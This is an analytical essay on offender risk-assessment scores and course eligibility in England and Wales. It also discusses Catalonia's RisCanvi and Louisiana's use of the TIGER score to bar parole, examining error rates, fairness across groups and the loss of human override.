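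Old answers can distort the OVP score too, because it also uses OASys. OGRS does not use those answers, so a person can have an up-to-date OGRS score and an outdated PNI total. Software that combined the two would not flag the difference unless its designers had made it check the dates.

The Prison Reform Trust's *Offender Management and Sentence Planning* (2018), an information sheet for prisoners last updated in February 2026, says staff should also review an assessment after any significant event that changes the sentence plan or the way they manage the person's risk. A prisoner who thinks his assessment is too old can apply to the prison's offender management unit for a review, or make a formal complaint if the old assessment is holding up his progress. To use either route to get onto the course, he would first have to realise that an old answer was keeping him off it.

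Workload probably explains some of the delay, at least in probation. The National Audit Office reports that staff told HMPPS an initial risk assessment and sentence plan took 7.2 hours on average, while HMPPS thought six hours should be enough. Probation officers were working at about 118% of capacity between January 2022 and April 2024, and that figure was an underestimate because HMPPS had misjudged how long tasks take.

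HMPPS responded to the evaluation by strengthening its guidance on timely, good-quality OASys assessments. It also expects ARNS, the tool replacing OASys, to cut assessment time by about a fifth. Faster assessments would allow more frequent reviews, although staff might equally spend the saved time on other work.

### The Effective Proposal Framework

When people are being sentenced or preparing for release, probation staff use another piece of software, the Effective Proposal Framework, to turn these rules into a list of options. The Probation Service's public description of the tool, also titled *Effective Proposal Framework*, calls it a rule-based system for supporting decisions. Staff must use it for nearly every pre-sentence report and when planning most releases from prison. In May 2023 they created 6,182 records for pre-sentence reports and 3,122 for release plans.

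The practitioner enters details of the person, the offence, and the level of risk and need. The software compares these with the criteria for every available course, treatment and licence condition, and lists only those the person fully qualifies for. Accredited programmes appear above unaccredited interventions. The same details always produce the same list, except where services differ between areas. The practitioner then chooses what to propose.

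The practitioner can also open a second list of everything the person did not qualify for. To pick something from it, she must check that she filled in the form correctly and then write down her reasons. The software alerts her manager. The Probation Service monitors such overrides nationally and warns staff that an override is "contrary to policy and, potentially, legislation". But it also gives the example of a person who falls just short of the criteria for a service and gets a place after the practitioner has talked to a manager.

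The shortlist is a default that practitioners can override, but adding a course takes more effort than passing one over. To propose a course for someone who does not qualify, a practitioner has to notice that it is missing, look for it in another list, justify her choice and expect her manager to hear about it. The Probation Service describes no comparable steps for passing over a course on the shortlist. A busy practitioner therefore has good reason not to challenge a refusal, and national figures on overrides would help to show how many practitioners leave refusals unchallenged.

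A central group called the Effective Targeting Team controls the shortlist. It sets the rules using criteria from the officials responsible for each intervention, and an outside company, Ctrl O, runs the platform and helps to configure it. The team changes the settings regularly, sometimes daily or weekly. If officials raise a course's minimum score, the course could disappear from the shortlist the same day for some of the people being assessed across England and Wales.

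### The tighter rules of February 2025

HMPPS made a large change of this kind in February 2025, when it narrowed eligibility. Mahmood (2025), explaining the change to Parliament as Lord Chancellor, said that around 13,000 accredited programmes had not taken place in the three years to March 2024. She said the offenders had done what the courts expected of them, but probation had been unable to deliver the courses in time.

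From 14 February, HMPPS applied these rules to the courses it was then running:

- A person whose offending involved domestic abuse needed at least a medium rating on the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment. They also needed one of the following: an OGRS score of 50% or more, an RSR score of 3% or more, or a high or very high rating for risk of serious harm (RoSH).
- A person convicted of a sexual offence needed a qualifying OSP score and one of the same three results.
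- Everyone else needed an OGRS score of 50% or more, and either an RSR score of 3% or more or a high or very high RoSH rating.

Any one result on the list is enough to pass the risk test for Building Choices. The February rules require at least two, and one of them must be OGRS except in the domestic abuse and sexual offence groups. The violence score, OVP, has no role. The RoSH rating, which a member of staff assigns, can now decide the case.

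Adding conditions to save places, such as requiring two results instead of one, generally also means that more people are refused by mistake. Suppose a man should pass on two measures, but each has a one in ten chance of wrongly putting him below its threshold. He would miss out 1% of the time if passing either were enough, because both results would have to be wrong, and 19% of the time if he had to pass both, because a single error would exclude him. The real difference would be smaller, because the scores draw on the same criminal record and their errors tend to occur together.

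People who no longer get a course stay under supervision, and Mahmood said that all their other requirements would still apply. It is less clear what they receive instead of the course. In *Prisons*, a written answer to Parliament on behalf of the ministry, Richards (2026) said that a supportive culture and skilled staff were probably the best way to help lower-risk people stop offending. That may be true for someone with a 10% chance of reoffending, but the February rules also exclude people whose chance is above 50%.

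It is unclear whether the rules still apply in late 2026. HMPPS called them short-term in its briefing but gave no end date, and there seems to be no public notice withdrawing or extending them. They covered the courses then running, which Building Choices was designed to replace. HMPPS's June 2025 list of accredited programmes still included older courses, such as the Thinking Skills Programme, alongside Building Choices. By the summer of 2026, a Ministry of Justice job advertisement for The Verne prison in Dorset described Building Choices as having replaced several of them.

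The February rules may therefore be ending along with the courses they governed. Or HMPPS may have carried them over to Building Choices in the community, since its briefing said all new orders were subject to them. Anyone refused a course on probation would need to ask which rules the service had used.

The shortage of places that led to these rules continues. The Verne was advertising for a second team because demand was so high. Offenders who pass every test can also miss out on a course because of local staffing. Since January 2022, probation units with the worst staffing problems, which HMPPS labels "Red", have been allowed to stop running accredited programmes altogether. The National Audit Office found that an average of 18 of the 108 units were Red in 2024–25, and that 12 of those were in London.

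### Three cases under two sets of rules

Aaron, Ben and Carl are imaginary men facing community sentences. None has a history of domestic abuse or sexual offending. Aaron and Ben have medium need on the PNI, and Carl has high need.

| | Aaron | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | OGRS 62%, RSR 1.5%, medium RoSH | OGRS 40%, OVP 35% | OGRS 49%, OVP 29%, RSR 0.9% |
| Building Choices | Eligible | Eligible | Refused |
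| February 2025 rules | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Aaron qualifies for Building Choices on two measures, an OGRS score above 50% and an RSR score above 1%. Under the February rules, his OGRS score is still high enough, but he also needs an RSR score of 3% or a high risk of serious harm (RoSH) rating, and he has neither. He would get in if his practitioner rated his RoSH as high instead of medium. His OGRS score would also have been enough, with no change to his RoSH rating, if his offence had involved domestic abuse and he had a medium rating for it.

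The practitioner's RoSH rating therefore has more effect than it appears to. It is a human judgement, but once she enters it, the rule uses it like any other number. She may have chosen "medium" for reasons to do with supervision, without knowing that it would keep Aaron off a course.

Ben qualifies for Building Choices because of his violence score. That score doesn't help him under the February rules, and his OGRS score of 40% is too low for him to qualify any other way, even with a very high RoSH rating. This is an odd result for a policy meant to concentrate on the most dangerous people. It happens because the rules require everyone outside the domestic abuse and sexual offence groups to have a high chance of general reoffending, and most general reoffending is less serious crime.

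Carl fails both sets of rules. For Building Choices, he is one point short on both OGRS and OVP, and a tenth of a point short on RSR. An RSR score of 2.9% would be just below the February threshold, but it would easily get him into Building Choices. His high need makes no difference, because the PNI is used only to exclude people who have passed the risk test, not to admit people who have failed it. A man with an OGRS score of 50% and a PNI total of 3 would get a place ahead of him.

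That ordering is hard to defend on the evidence about who benefits, because the course aims to change serious problems with self-control or relationships. The defence has to be that a threshold must be set somewhere. HMPPS does not seem to regard the present risk thresholds as final, since it began collecting data after the trial so that it could adjust them later.

Carl's one chance is the override. His case is almost identical to the Probation Service's example of a near miss. His practitioner could pick Building Choices from the second list, explain that he has high need and falls just short on three separate scores, and get her manager's agreement. The court could then consider the course, which it cannot do without a recommendation.

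### How much of the process is automatic

People make judgements at several points between the questionnaire and the first session. The effect of removing these judgements would vary a good deal between points.

| Point in the process | What a person decides now | What would remain without that judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OASys assessment | How to answer questions about attitudes, relationships and behaviour | OGRS and other scores based on the criminal record, with no PNI total |
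| Domestic abuse and RoSH ratings | Which level fits the person overall | The last rating on file, however old, or none |
| Proposal for a sentence or release plan | Which options to propose, and whether to override the shortlist | The shortlist, with every near miss refused |
| Sentencing | Whether to impose a course that probation has recommended | A course for everyone with a recommendation |
| "What Works for Me" meeting | How to adapt the course, and whether Building Choices Plus would suit the person better | A version chosen by score, with adaptations only for needs already on file |
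| Local delivery | Whether the course runs, and who starts next | A queue in order of score or date |

Not all of these judgements apply to everyone. *Accredited Programme Sentences and Starts Ad Hoc* (2025), an official statistical release, includes some people whom probation assessed as suitable only after sentencing, so no judge had considered the course for them. The Effective Proposal Framework covers sentencing and release planning, so its override list does not help a prisoner who wants to take the course before release.

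Removing the OASys assessor would damage the current process most, because the need test would have no input. It is also the least likely change, since the service relies on these assessments for much more than courses. The practitioner who reviews the shortlist would be far easier to remove. The thresholds, the database and software that lists eligible courses already exist, so HMPPS would only have to stop offering the second list.

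The three low-need participants in the trial would have lost access earlier. They qualified because a member of staff had rated their risk of domestic abuse as medium or higher. Software could apply the same exception automatically, but someone would still have to make that assessment and keep it up to date.

No official description of these systems describes software admitting or refusing people without a human decision. The Probation Service says that practitioners using its tool always make the final choice using their professional judgement, except for a few licence conditions that the law makes compulsory. Fully automated access to courses is possible in future in England and Wales, but it has not been documented there.

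Refusals are closer to automatic than admissions. Before Aaron can start Building Choices, a practitioner has to propose it, a court has to impose it and a facilitator has to meet him. Carl can be refused without any of them doing anything. The software leaves the course off his shortlist, and he won't get a place unless his practitioner goes looking for it.

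## Who is wrongly refused, and whether errors fall equally

Carl misses Building Choices by one point on two scores and a tenth of a point on a third. Whether his refusal is a mistake depends on why he fell short. His record may contain an error, or lack an answer that the rule needs. The formula may score people like him too low. Or HMPPS may have set the threshold where it did because it had too few places, in which case everything in his file could be correct. Checking the file could catch a wrong conviction date, but it would not show that the threshold was in the wrong place.

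### Wrong records and missing answers

Prisoners who spoke to Statewatch described OASys reports that gave the wrong offence or number of offences, or attributed a co-defendant's details to them. Several people from ethnic minorities said that assessors had added a "gangs" label without evidence. These few accounts cannot show how common such errors are, but government researchers found a similar problem when they built experimental models from the records of 274,811 people. The probation case system and the Police National Computer sometimes held different criminal histories for the same person. Their paper, *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025), recommends new tools to help staff summarise criminal histories with fewer errors.

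Most of the errors that prisoners described would raise a score, so they are more likely to get someone onto a course than to keep him off it. Missing answers have the opposite effect, because a person without a full OASys assessment has no OVP score and no PNI total. He therefore loses one way of passing the risk test and normally cannot pass the need test.

These gaps were uneven in the 2018 data. Craik and colleagues reported that about 60% of White people had a full assessment, compared with 53% of Black people and 47% of Asian people. Staff are more likely to assess people with longer or more serious records, which may explain the lower figure for Asian people, who reoffended less. It does not explain the one for Black people, who reoffended at almost the same rate as White people, 48%. Staff who want to refer someone can complete a missing assessment first, but software that treated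 a blank as a fail would refuse that person.

### One threshold, several error rates

Suppose a service scores 1,000 people and applies a threshold, but gives nobody a course, to see who reoffends without one. Of the 1,000 people, 400 do.

| | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold (admitted) | 240 | 140 | 380 |
| Below the threshold (refused) | 160 | 460 | 620 |
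| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The table contains several error rates:

- Of the 400 people who reoffend, the rule refuses 160, or 40%. This is the false negative rate.
- Of the 600 who do not reoffend, the rule admits 140, or 23%. This is the false positive rate.
- Of the 380 people admitted, 63% reoffend.
- Of the 620 people refused, 26% reoffend.

The 160 people who were refused a course and later reoffended make up 26% of all those refused and 40% of all those who reoffended. The first figure would be more useful to a governor reviewing refusals, and the second to a campaigner concerned about how many future reoffenders get no help.

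The next table shows what happens to the same 1,000 people, with the same scores, if the service has 550 places or only 200.

| | 550 places | 380 places | 200 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders admitted | 310 | 240 | 145 |
| Reoffenders refused | 90 | 160 | 255 |
| False negative rate | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of those admitted who reoffend | 56% | 63% | 73% |
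| Share of those refused who reoffend | 20% | 26% | 32% |
| Correct classifications overall | 67% | 70% | 69% |

Cutting the places from 380 to 200 shuts out another 95 people who go on to reoffend, although the formula and everyone's records are unchanged. Overall accuracy, the figure a service might be most inclined to publish, hardly changes. The share of admitted people who reoffend rises, so a service that judged itself on that share would think it was targeting its courses better.

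A refusal is wrongful if better information would have put the person above the threshold, or if the threshold has no better justification than a shortage of staff. The 160 reoffenders refused at the original threshold cannot all be described as wrongly refused, because even a well-calibrated score does not distinguish them from the other 460.

Better information is sometimes available. Setchi and colleagues found that men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in their data to commit serious violence later. The current score for serious violence does not include behaviour in custody, so it probably underestimates the risk that some of these men pose.

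Even with more than 1,500 variables to choose from and nine years of follow-up, the researchers' best models were usually wrong when they flagged someone as likely to commit serious violence. The prediction came true for about one in five of the men flagged and one in 15 of the women.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about the same person

Setchi and colleagues also tried three kinds of model on the same data. For men, on a measure where guessing would score about 0.045, the three scored 0.137, 0.139 and 0.140. The choice of model barely affects overall accuracy, but it could still affect individuals if the models are wrong about different people.

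In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured how often that happens with RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It combines 20 static and 23 dynamic factors and rates each prisoner as low, medium or high risk. Staff consider the rating when they advise on parole, change the conditions of a sentence or plan rehabilitation.

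Singh and Castillo used 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They counted people as having reoffended if they went back to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. A simple count of returns would be wrong, because some people return for crimes committed before their release. To identify reoffending, the researchers turned the legal rules into a program and refined it until its results matched those of specialists at the Catalan justice department. They then fitted their models to earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended.

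Each model was a points system with non-negative whole-number weights, so progress on a dynamic factor could never raise a prisoner's score. The researchers ran the search ten times with different random seeds. Each time, they kept models whose error was within one percentage point of that run's best and whose error rates differed little between groups. This left 78 models, any of which Catalonia could reasonably have adopted.

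Two randomly chosen models from this set gave the same result for a randomly chosen person 91% of the time. All 78 models gave the same result for about 70% of people. The other 30% would have been rated high risk under some models and low risk under others, and most were close to the threshold.

This is much more agreement than accuracy alone guarantees. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) of the K × (K − 1) / 2 pairs of models disagree about that person. Disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone. With 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time, roughly the error rate in the Catalan test, two models might agree on only 54% of people. The actual figure was 91% because the models tended to be wrong about the same people, even though their weights differed a good deal.

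Singh and Castillo conclude that the problem is limited, which is reasonable for the prison population as a whole but less reassuring for the 30% who get mixed answers. The models disagree only about these people, so two models chosen at random would differ about one of them roughly three times in ten. The 30% is also a minimum, since adding more models to the set could raise this share but not lower it. The researchers kept only models with small gaps between groups and no negative weights. Earlier studies without those restrictions, including some on American data, often found more disagreement.

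A refusal close to the threshold is therefore partly arbitrary. Any threshold separates people who are nearly alike, but here the score itself may also depend on which of several equally accurate formulas was used. Carl could accept that his score of 49 was below the threshold of 50, but he could not know whether another such formula, perhaps one from a different random seed, would have given him 52.

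The change from OGRS3 to OGRS4 in England and Wales raises the same issue. Craik and colleagues found that the two versions ranked people almost equally well. But for people in their fifties, the average score was 29% on OGRS3 and 36% on OGRS4, while 31% reoffended. Unless the ministry has adjusted OGRS4 since that test, the switch will move some people in this age group above the 50% threshold.

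Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, so that the institution bears the consequences of the doubt. They argue for this where a high score leads to punishment. For a course with a minimum score, the rule would work against prisoners, because the lowest score is the most likely to exclude them. The equivalent rule for a course would admit anyone whom at least one model puts above the threshold, but that would need more places, which services lack. A lottery among the people the models disagree about would better reflect the uncertainty, although Singh and Castillo note that people often dislike random decisions. They also think that RisCanvi should not drive rehabilitation at all, for the reason Barabas gave: a forecast of risk does not identify what would reduce it.

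### Why error rates differ between groups

A score can be fair to two groups in different ways. It is equally calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they belong to. It has equal error rates if both groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. A score can rarely meet both standards when one group reoffends more than the other.

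Group A is the 1,000 people from the worked example, of whom 40% reoffend. Group B is another 1,000 people, of whom 30% reoffend. If the score is equally trustworthy for both, so that 63% of those admitted and 26% of those refused reoffend in each group, the numbers for Group B must be as follows.

| Group B | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 71 | 41 | 112 |
| Refused | 229 | 659 | 888 |
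| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The rule now refuses 76% of the people in Group B who go on to reoffend, compared with 40% in Group A. Its false positive rate is 6% in Group B and 23% in Group A. The same cutoff applies to both groups, but fewer people in Group B have high scores, so a larger share of its reoffenders score below the cutoff.

The general relationship is

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

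where p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of those admitted who reoffend, and m is the false negative rate. If v and m are the same for two groups but p is not, their false positive rates must differ. The only ways out are equal reoffending rates or perfect prediction. A service could lower the threshold for Group B until the false negative rates matched, but then it would be giving places to people in Group B while refusing people in Group A with the same risk.

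This arithmetic was behind the best-known dispute about risk scores. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score used in a Florida county. *Machine Bias* reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both claims could be true, because recorded reoffending was higher among the Black defendants.

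ProPublica's readers mostly worried about false positives, since a defendant could lose his freedom because of a high score. If a high score had instead been required for a place on a course, false negatives would have mattered more. White defendants who went on to reoffend would have been wrongly refused more often than Black defendants who did, because COMPAS more often rated them low risk.

How far a service can narrow these gaps depends on how good its current formula is. On the 2019 releases, the RisCanvi model in use missed 84% of the people who reoffended, and its false negative rate differed by up to 15 percentage points between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Singh and Castillo's lowest-score method missed 31%, and its largest gap was about six points. A service with a bad formula can improve accuracy and fairness together, and has to trade one against the other only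 after making those improvements.

### Ethnicity, sex and age in the English scores

The best recent figures for England and Wales come from the same 2018 group. Craik and colleagues report the following rates and C-indices for OGRS3. The predicted rates here are the actual rates adjusted by the published gaps.

| Group | Average predicted rate | Actual rate | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 52.8% | 48.9% | 0.732 |
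| Black | 51.8% | 49.0% | 0.708 |
| Asian | 43.3% | 39.8% | 0.735 |
| Mixed ethnicity | 57.2% | 53.5% | 0.714 |
| Men | 51.0% | 47.4% | 0.730 |
| Women | 46.0% | 40.5% | 0.773 |
| Aged 18–20 | 55.2% | 52.7% | 0.677 |
| Aged 25–29 | 55.6% | 49.5% | 0.715 |
| Aged 50–59 | 28.9% | 30.9% | 0.765 |

OGRS3 overestimated reoffending by about three to four points in every ethnic group. It was somewhat worse at ranking Black people and people of mixed ethnicity by risk, and clearly worse at ranking the youngest adults. Decisions based on its scores will therefore admit or refuse the wrong people more often in these groups.

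People in their fifties are the exception to the overestimates. Among those with a full OASys assessment, the most likely candidates for a course, the average score was 35.8% but 42.5% reoffended. If the rule is meant to admit people with at least a 50% chance of reoffending, this is the group in which OGRS3 most clearly excluded people who should have qualified.

These averages do not measure the share of each group's reoffenders who scored below 50%. The example of Group B suggests this share was probably larger among women and Asian people, because fewer of them reoffend. To someone who needs help and doesn't get it, this share may matter more than whether the score was well calibrated.

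The RSR score for serious reoffending underestimated risk more for Black people and people of mixed ethnicity than for White people. Among people with a full assessment, Black and White people had the same average score, about 2.2%, but 4.4% of the Black group had a proven serious reoffence in the next two years, compared with 2.8% of the White group. For people of mixed ethnicity, the average score was 2.6% and the actual rate 4.6%. The rules of February 2025 required most people to have an RSR score of 3% or a high rating for risk of serious harm to get a place, so an underestimate of this size could easily have excluded someone.

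That gap may mean the score is missing real risk among Black people, and so wrongly refusing some of them. Or the police and courts may be more likely to detect and convict a Black person for the same behaviour, which would inflate the recorded rate. Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner who now helps to run a social enterprise, told Statewatch that Black people may look riskier in the data because the police stop, search and charge them more often. This explanation is probably stronger for drug possession than for murder or grievous bodily harm, where detection depends less on whom the police choose to stop, but it may still account for part of the difference.

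In their experimental models, Setchi and colleagues found that false positive rates for five ethnic groups were within the margin of error after controlling for differences in reoffending rates and in characteristics such as age. This is somewhat reassuring, but differences in reoffending rates produce unequal errors, so controlling for them removes much of what critics object to. The test also covered only false positives, while someone refused a course would want to know about false negatives.

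For small groups, there may be too little data to tell whether errors fall equally. The 2018 data included 153 men of mixed ethnicity with a history of sexual offending. Three of them committed another contact sexual offence, which is too few for any statistical test to establish whether a score is fair. The Canadian case *Ewert v Canada* also centred on a lack of validation for a minority group.

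### When an inflated score helps

OGRS3 overestimated women's reoffending by 5.6 points. This error can help women when a higher score gives them access to a course, though it would usually be unfair to them. Suppose Joanne, a woman on probation, has an OGRS3 score of 52% when 47% would be nearer the truth. The error gets her onto Building Choices, but it may also get her closer supervision than she needs. If the ministry corrected the formula, she would have fewer appointments but would not get onto the course.

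The violence score errs the other way for women. The version of OVP in use at the time predicted that 23.8% of women would reoffend violently, and 27.5% did. Women are therefore too likely to qualify for Building Choices through the general score and not likely enough to qualify through the violence score. Whether the two errors cancel out depends on which score is closer to its threshold.

Heavier policing of a man's street can also raise his score. He may then get a course that an equally active offender elsewhere misses, but he may also stay longer in a higher-security prison. Calling the score biased "against" a group can't describe both effects. A service would have to check each decision that uses the score separately, and a correction that makes one decision fairer could make another less fair.

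### How a refusal affects later assessments

A course gives a prisoner a chance to change and a way to prove it. If Ryan never gets a place, staff will have less evidence of progress the next time they answer the OASys questions about his thinking and attitudes. Those answers may stay the same, and so may the violence score and the staff ratings that depend on them. Catalonia's list of risk factors includes a limited response to psychological or psychiatric treatment, and someone who has never had treatment cannot show a good response to it.

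An old score may still be used against a prisoner after staff have corrected it. Singh and Castillo cite press reports of cases where Catalan staff lowered a prisoner's high RisCanvi rating and explained why, but prosecutors still quoted the original rating to oppose his release.

Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, modelled what can happen when one assessment affects the next. Each assessment in the model has one of two results, high risk (X = 1) or low risk (X = 0). The probability of a high-risk result at assessment number i is

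pᵢ = pᵢ₋₁ × i / (i + 1) + Xᵢ₋₁ × 1 / (i + 1)

The probability of being rated high risk at each assessment is a weighted average of the previous probability and the previous result. Two identical people both start at 50%. If the first is rated high risk by chance and the second low risk, their probabilities at the next assessment are 67% and 33%. The first result has a weight of one third and the tenth has a weight of one twelfth, so early results matter most and each person's probability gradually settles.

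The process is mathematically the same as Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball from an urn containing one red and one blue ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After many draws the proportion of blue balls settles at a value that can be anywhere between none and all. Laufer's simulations suggest that a bias too small for an ordinary validation study to detect can grow over repeated decisions into a visible difference between groups. Validation studies usually miss this growth because they score people once and follow them for a year or two.

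The result depends on the strong assumptions that the assessments are identical and evenly spaced, that the order of past results makes no difference, and that a high-risk result always makes another one more likely. The last assumption is plausible when a high score leads to detention or a curfew that makes someone lose their job, but much less plausible when it leads to a course that works.

For course eligibility, part of the loop may run in reverse. Ryan's low score keeps him off the course, and if the course would have helped, he is more likely to reoffend. One more conviction would probably lift his score over the threshold, but he would then qualify only after another victim had been harmed. Laufer's model better describes the other decisions that depend on Ryan's assessments, such as his security category or his release, where not having taken the course may count against him for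 years. How strong this effect is in England and Wales seems to be unknown.

Refusals and admissions can also affect the formula. Setchi and colleagues point out that their models do not account for the extra supervision and support that the riskiest people already receive. If courses go to people with high scores and reduce their reoffending, a formula fitted to the results will underestimate the risk that similar people would pose without help. The next version could then exclude the kind of people the course had helped. This distortion is probably small for courses that cut reoffending by only a few percentage points.

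### The developers' reply

The developers of the English scores defend them mainly for their consistency. Craik and colleagues write that the scores are meant to reduce individual bias by making practitioners' decisions more consistent and fair. Setchi and colleagues add that research from more than 30 countries suggests structured tools predict violence better than clinical judgement alone. Without a score, officers might disagree about the same person, and Singh and Castillo cite evidence that both experts and laypeople tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending.

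This is a good argument, and the errors in the tables above support it in one respect. Researchers could find that OGRS3 underestimates reoffending among people in their fifties because the error is consistent. Nobody could draw up a similar table for the private hunches of thousands of probation officers, which may well be worse.

But consistency also makes a wrong refusal harder to escape. Different officers make different mistakes, so a person who meets a harsh one may later meet a lenient one. Setchi and colleagues say that scores are "never the sole determinant" of a decision about an offender. That would no longer be true if a service refused people on the score alone, and a man of 55 whom the formula underestimates would get the same wrong answer in every prison he moved to.

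## What changes when nobody can overrule the score

In most places, an official could at least overrule the score for that man of 55. Since 1 August 2024, nobody has had that power for Louisiana prisoners seeking parole (early release under supervision). Louisiana's rule controls release rather than access to courses, and it requires a low score, the opposite of the rule for Building Choices. It is still the best-documented example of a law turning an advisory score into a barrier.

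### From a guide to courses to a bar on parole

The score is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Sociologist Ed Shihadeh and lawyer Keith Nordyke, both of Louisiana State University (LSU), developed it with the state corrections department, using a federal grant of $1.75 million. In April 2025, ProPublica and the New Orleans newsroom Verite News published an investigation of how the state now uses it. Nordyke told the reporters that prisons were meant to follow the usual risk principle and give the people at highest risk a lot of counselling, therapy and job training.

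LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), a university article written when TIGER was three years old, put TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more. The tool it replaced had 13 questions and an accuracy of 62%, which Shihadeh compared to a coin flip. The article does not explain what these percentages measure. According to the article, the old tool placed most prisoners in the middle of the risk range, while TIGER placed most of them towards the low-risk end. This gave the parole board a reason to release more people. LSU credited TIGER with helping to cut the prison population from more than 35,000 in 2017 to fewer than 27,000, although the state had also widened parole eligibility in 2017.

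TIGER was meant to bring help to high-risk people, but one early use steered some help away from them. The Louisiana Parole Project, a charity that helps people after release, told LSU that it used TIGER to choose clients and that high-risk people were less likely to suit its mentoring.

The parole board began using TIGER in 2018 as one piece of evidence among several. Members gave it different weight, and some refused parole to everyone rated moderate or high risk. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the board for four years, told ProPublica that he cared more about what a person had achieved in prison and would not reject someone for being a moderate risk.

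Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) ended that choice. A prisoner can now get parole only if all of these conditions hold:

- Every member of the panel votes in favour.
- He has had no major disciplinary offence in the 36 months before he becomes eligible. The earlier period was 12 months.
- He has completed at least 100 hours of pre-release programming, if his prison offers it.
- He has completed drug or alcohol treatment, if he needs it.
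- He has completed a literacy, basic education or job skills course, or has a high school equivalency certificate.
- He has a low-risk rating from a validated instrument that the corrections secretary has approved.

Before Louisiana's 2024 law, a low-risk rating made parole easier to get but was not required. Parole normally took all three votes on a panel, but two were enough for a prisoner who met a list of conditions that included the rating. The new law applied most of that list to everyone and made a low-risk rating a requirement for parole.

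The condition about programming makes an exception for prisons that do not offer it, but the condition about risk has no exceptions. A man can therefore complete every course the law requires and still fail because of a score that those courses cannot change. The law does not name TIGER, so the corrections secretary could approve a different instrument, which might change the result for thousands of people. The secretary cannot, however, change the score in an individual case.

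A separate law abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August 2024 (Sanders, 2024, *An Act of Regression*). The score therefore matters to people already in prison for earlier crimes, a group that will shrink.

### Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen

About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, although some would not qualify for parole anyway. Most of the inputs come from a prisoner's past and, according to ProPublica, include his crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and any earlier failures on parole. The rating does not take into account anything he does in prison to rehabilitate himself.

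Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. His daughter had prepared a room for him. Two months before his parole hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible because the TIGER risk score put him at moderate risk. Past violations weigh heavily in the score, so this was probably partly because he had broken his parole conditions decades earlier by drinking and staying out after curfew.

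Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar criminal history, but his hearing took place in 2021. His prison's warden told the board that Allen had worked hard to overcome his addictions and had taken classes even when they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member, Alvin Roche' Jr., asked him whether the instrument might be wrong, and Allen said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober and working full time as a truck driver, and he had not broken his parole conditions.

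Allen's success does not prove that his score was wrong. Many people with a moderate risk do not reoffend, and reporters looking for a contrast would naturally choose a man who had done well. The comparison is still useful because the two men had the same score and similar records. In 2021 the board could hear the warden, question Allen and decide whether the score suited him, but in 2024 nobody was allowed to consider whether Alexander's score suited him.

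### The fall in paroles

Louisiana paroled an average of 32 people a month in 2023 and six a month after the law took effect. The score does not account for the whole fall, because the same law also lengthened the disciplinary period and required unanimous votes. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score. This is the clearest measure of the score's own effect, but it leaves out people who never got a hearing date.

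In January 2026, ProPublica and Verite News published a second analysis, which compared Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office with the two years before. His first two years include seven months before the new law applied.

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings leading to parole | 48% | 26% |

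If the board had kept granting parole at the old rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases instead of 185. Fewer people reached the board, and it also refused a larger share of those who did. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, gave another reason for the decline. He said the 2017 reforms had temporarily enlarged the pool of eligible prisoners, and that many of those still inside had committed violent or sexual offences, which made their cases harder.

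The board's own decisions suggest that people aren't necessarily kinder than scores. Landry had appointed five of its seven members, and one vote is enough to block a release. Ray Soileau's mother, whom he had assaulted, asked the board to release him, and so did the assistant chief of the police department that had arrested him. Four of the five members agreed, but the fifth refused, so Soileau must wait five years to apply again.

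In Louisiana, parole board members can use their discretion to deny parole to a prisoner scored as low risk, but not to grant it to one scored as moderate risk.

According to the corrections department's 2023 report, 22.2% of people released on parole returned to crime within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full sentences. This gap suggests that members of the older boards, who read the whole file (which in later years included TIGER), could distinguish lower-risk people from higher-risk ones. It does not measure the effect of parole, because the boards chose whom to release.

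### The argument from efficiency

State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, told a committee that hopeless petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. He wanted the system to "run more efficiently and effectively". But ProPublica found that the number of cases before the board had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

That figure does not quite refute him, since a board can hear fewer cases and still spend too much time on weak ones. But 1,785 hearings in two years is only about 17 a week. The law also does little to put deserving prisoners first. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024), an official summary of the act, the board must schedule hearings in the order that applications arrive, as far as possible. Any time saved therefore comes from hearing fewer people. A rule that moved low-risk applicants to the front of the queue would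 have met McMath's stated aim without excluding anyone.

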